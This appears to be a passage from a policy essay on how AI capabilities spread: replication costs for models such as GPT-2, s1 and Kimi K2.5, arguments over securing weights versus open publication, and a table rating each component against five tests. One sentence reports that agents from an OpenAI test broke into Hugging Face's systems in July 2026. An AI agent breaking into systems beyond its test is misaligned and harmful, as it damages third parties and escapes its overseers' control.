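Employers pay a great deal for experienced AI engineers. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. He had reasons to complain about a competitor, but other reports also described enormous offers. Few engineers have this experience, and they take it with them when they change jobs. California, where many of the companies are, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a rival.

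### An Nth Country question for AI

In an AI version of the Nth Country Experiment, a small, capable team would try to match a recent leading model using the published literature and as many chips as it wanted, but no outputs from closed models. No laboratory seems to have published such an experiment, but several open projects have tried parts of it.

The closest parallel in AI is GPT-2, a language model. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full model because it feared misuse. That August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent master's graduates of Brown University, published their own version, trained with about $50,000 of donated cloud computing. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, reproduced GPT-2 on one server in a day for $672. But GPT-2 was tiny by today's standards, and Karpathy was already an experienced AI researcher.

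Newer replications usually start from someone else's work. In early 2025 a Stanford-led team published s1, a reasoning model that beat an early version of o1 on competition mathematics. The team trained it in 26 minutes on 16 H100s, starting from an open model that Alibaba had already trained and using 1,000 examples with reasoning generated by a Google model. The last step of training can be cheap when other companies have already paid for the earlier ones.

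Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 gives a better idea of the whole cost. Epoch AI estimates that it took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train. At the H100 speed used earlier, that is

5.8 × 10^24 ÷ (3 × 10^14) ≈ 1.9 × 10^10 seconds, or about 5.4 million hours of work for one chip

That is 2,500 chips for 90 days, or about $30 million. K2.5 came out in January 2026 and scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's capability index. GPT-5, which was less than six months older, scored 150.0, and the margins of error overlap. By a speculative estimate, OpenAI used about 11 times as much computation for GPT-5.

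The $30 million leaves out failed experiments, salaries and the cost of data. Moonshot is a well-funded company rather than a small team, and Anthropic accuses it of distilling Claude. K2.5 is therefore good evidence that a follower can get close with modest hardware, but not that it could do so from published work alone.

Unlike the Livermore physicists, who had no way to find out whether their bomb would work, an AI team can run its model on public tests every day and correct its mistakes. This is a great advantage, and it makes up for some missing experience. Each trial uses chips, but we are assuming the team has those.

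On this evidence, a strong small team with enough chips could probably use published work to match the leading models from a year or two ago. Matching a model from the past few months without training on another model's answers would be much harder, and nobody has shown that a small team can do it. What a small team can achieve also depends on what companies continue to publish. A team in 2026 could read DeepSeek's papers and study dozens of open models, but a team in 2030 might have fewer recent papers and models to work from.

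### What to do about diffusion

Some people want companies and governments to guard weights and methods much more closely. A leading closed model exists in few places, and protecting it costs little compared with training it. The philosopher Toby Ord has the best objection. His 2022 study of the Manhattan Project, as Hatz summarises it, found that Soviet spies defeated the project's security. He argued that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the key ideas of AI would leak at a similar rate and rival teams would stay close behind.

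This argument is strong for methods but weaker for weights, because a spy cannot pass on a model by explaining it. Leó Szilárd's attempt to keep early fission research secret also concerned ideas. Katja Grace, in a 2015 study that Hatz reviews, found that his efforts had limited or ambiguous success at best.

Secrecy does harm even when it works. In a 2021 study of early plans for international control of atomic energy, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe argue that secrecy can badly damage an organisation's ability to think a decision through and undermine the trust that cooperation needs. They list excessive secrecy among the reasons support for the Baruch Plan faded. If only a few employees know how a company trained a model, few can notice a mistake or object to a risk. A company can avoid some of this harm by securing the weights while publishing what the model can do and how the company tested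 it.

Others accept that capabilities will spread and want to use the time before they do. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for cyber defenders to prepare, since they can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything as good. Hardware limits may lengthen this gap. An anonymous source in the Reuters report said Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to chips abroad.

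Six months may be too short for this plan. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a French non-profit, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital cannot do. Defenders also do not always get the access they need during the delay. When agents from an OpenAI test broke into the systems of the model-sharing company Hugging Face in July 2026, its staff tried to get help from closed models, but safeguards blocked their requests, so they used GLM-5.2, an open model. Six months might not be enough against a new pathogen even with full access.

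Supporters of open publication think cases like this show that they are right. Anyone can examine an open model, adapt it and run it without sending private data to another company. AISI researchers use open weights for some safety work. Z.ai argues that small security teams should not depend on a few closed companies for their tools. After the White House hinted at restrictions on Chinese models in July 2026, 235 companies signed a letter against limits on open models. Nvidia, whose chief executive circulated the letter, sells the chips people need to run open models, but the signatories also included companies that sell closed models, such as OpenAI and Google.

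The objection to releasing a model's weights is that nobody can reverse it. A company that finds a dangerous ability in a closed model can block it the same day, but every copy of an open model keeps it. Papadatos would not publish models with dangerous capabilities at all. Outsiders also can't examine everything about most open-weight models, because the developers keep their training data and some of their methods private. Z.ai tried a compromise with GLM-5.3, holding back the weights for about two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. The delay gave Z.ai time to find problems before the release, but did not help it fix any found afterward.

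### The components against the five tests

These positions fit some components better than others. A rule that works for weights, which a company can keep secure until they leak, may be useless for methods. The table shows how the tests apply to each component separately, though a developer needs every component except server access to train a leading model.

| Component | Can someone copy it without loss? | Can others make it independently? | Can the owner recall it once it is out? | Can an inspector count it? | Is production slow and visible? |
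|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | No | Only with a suitable design and factory | Sometimes, if someone finds it | Yes | Yes |
| Weights | Yes | Yes, with enough chips, data and skill | No | No, because copies leave no trace | Yes for leading models, but less each year for a given capability |
| Training methods | Yes | Yes, sometimes within months | No | No | No |
| Data | Yes | Mostly, apart from private records | No | No | Usually not |
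| Engineering skill | No, each person has to learn it | Yes, with time and chips to practise on | No | Only roughly, by counting people | Slow, but hard to see |
| Access to a server | No, but customers can copy the answers | Only with a comparable model | Yes, though banned users may return | Yes, from the company's records | Does not apply |
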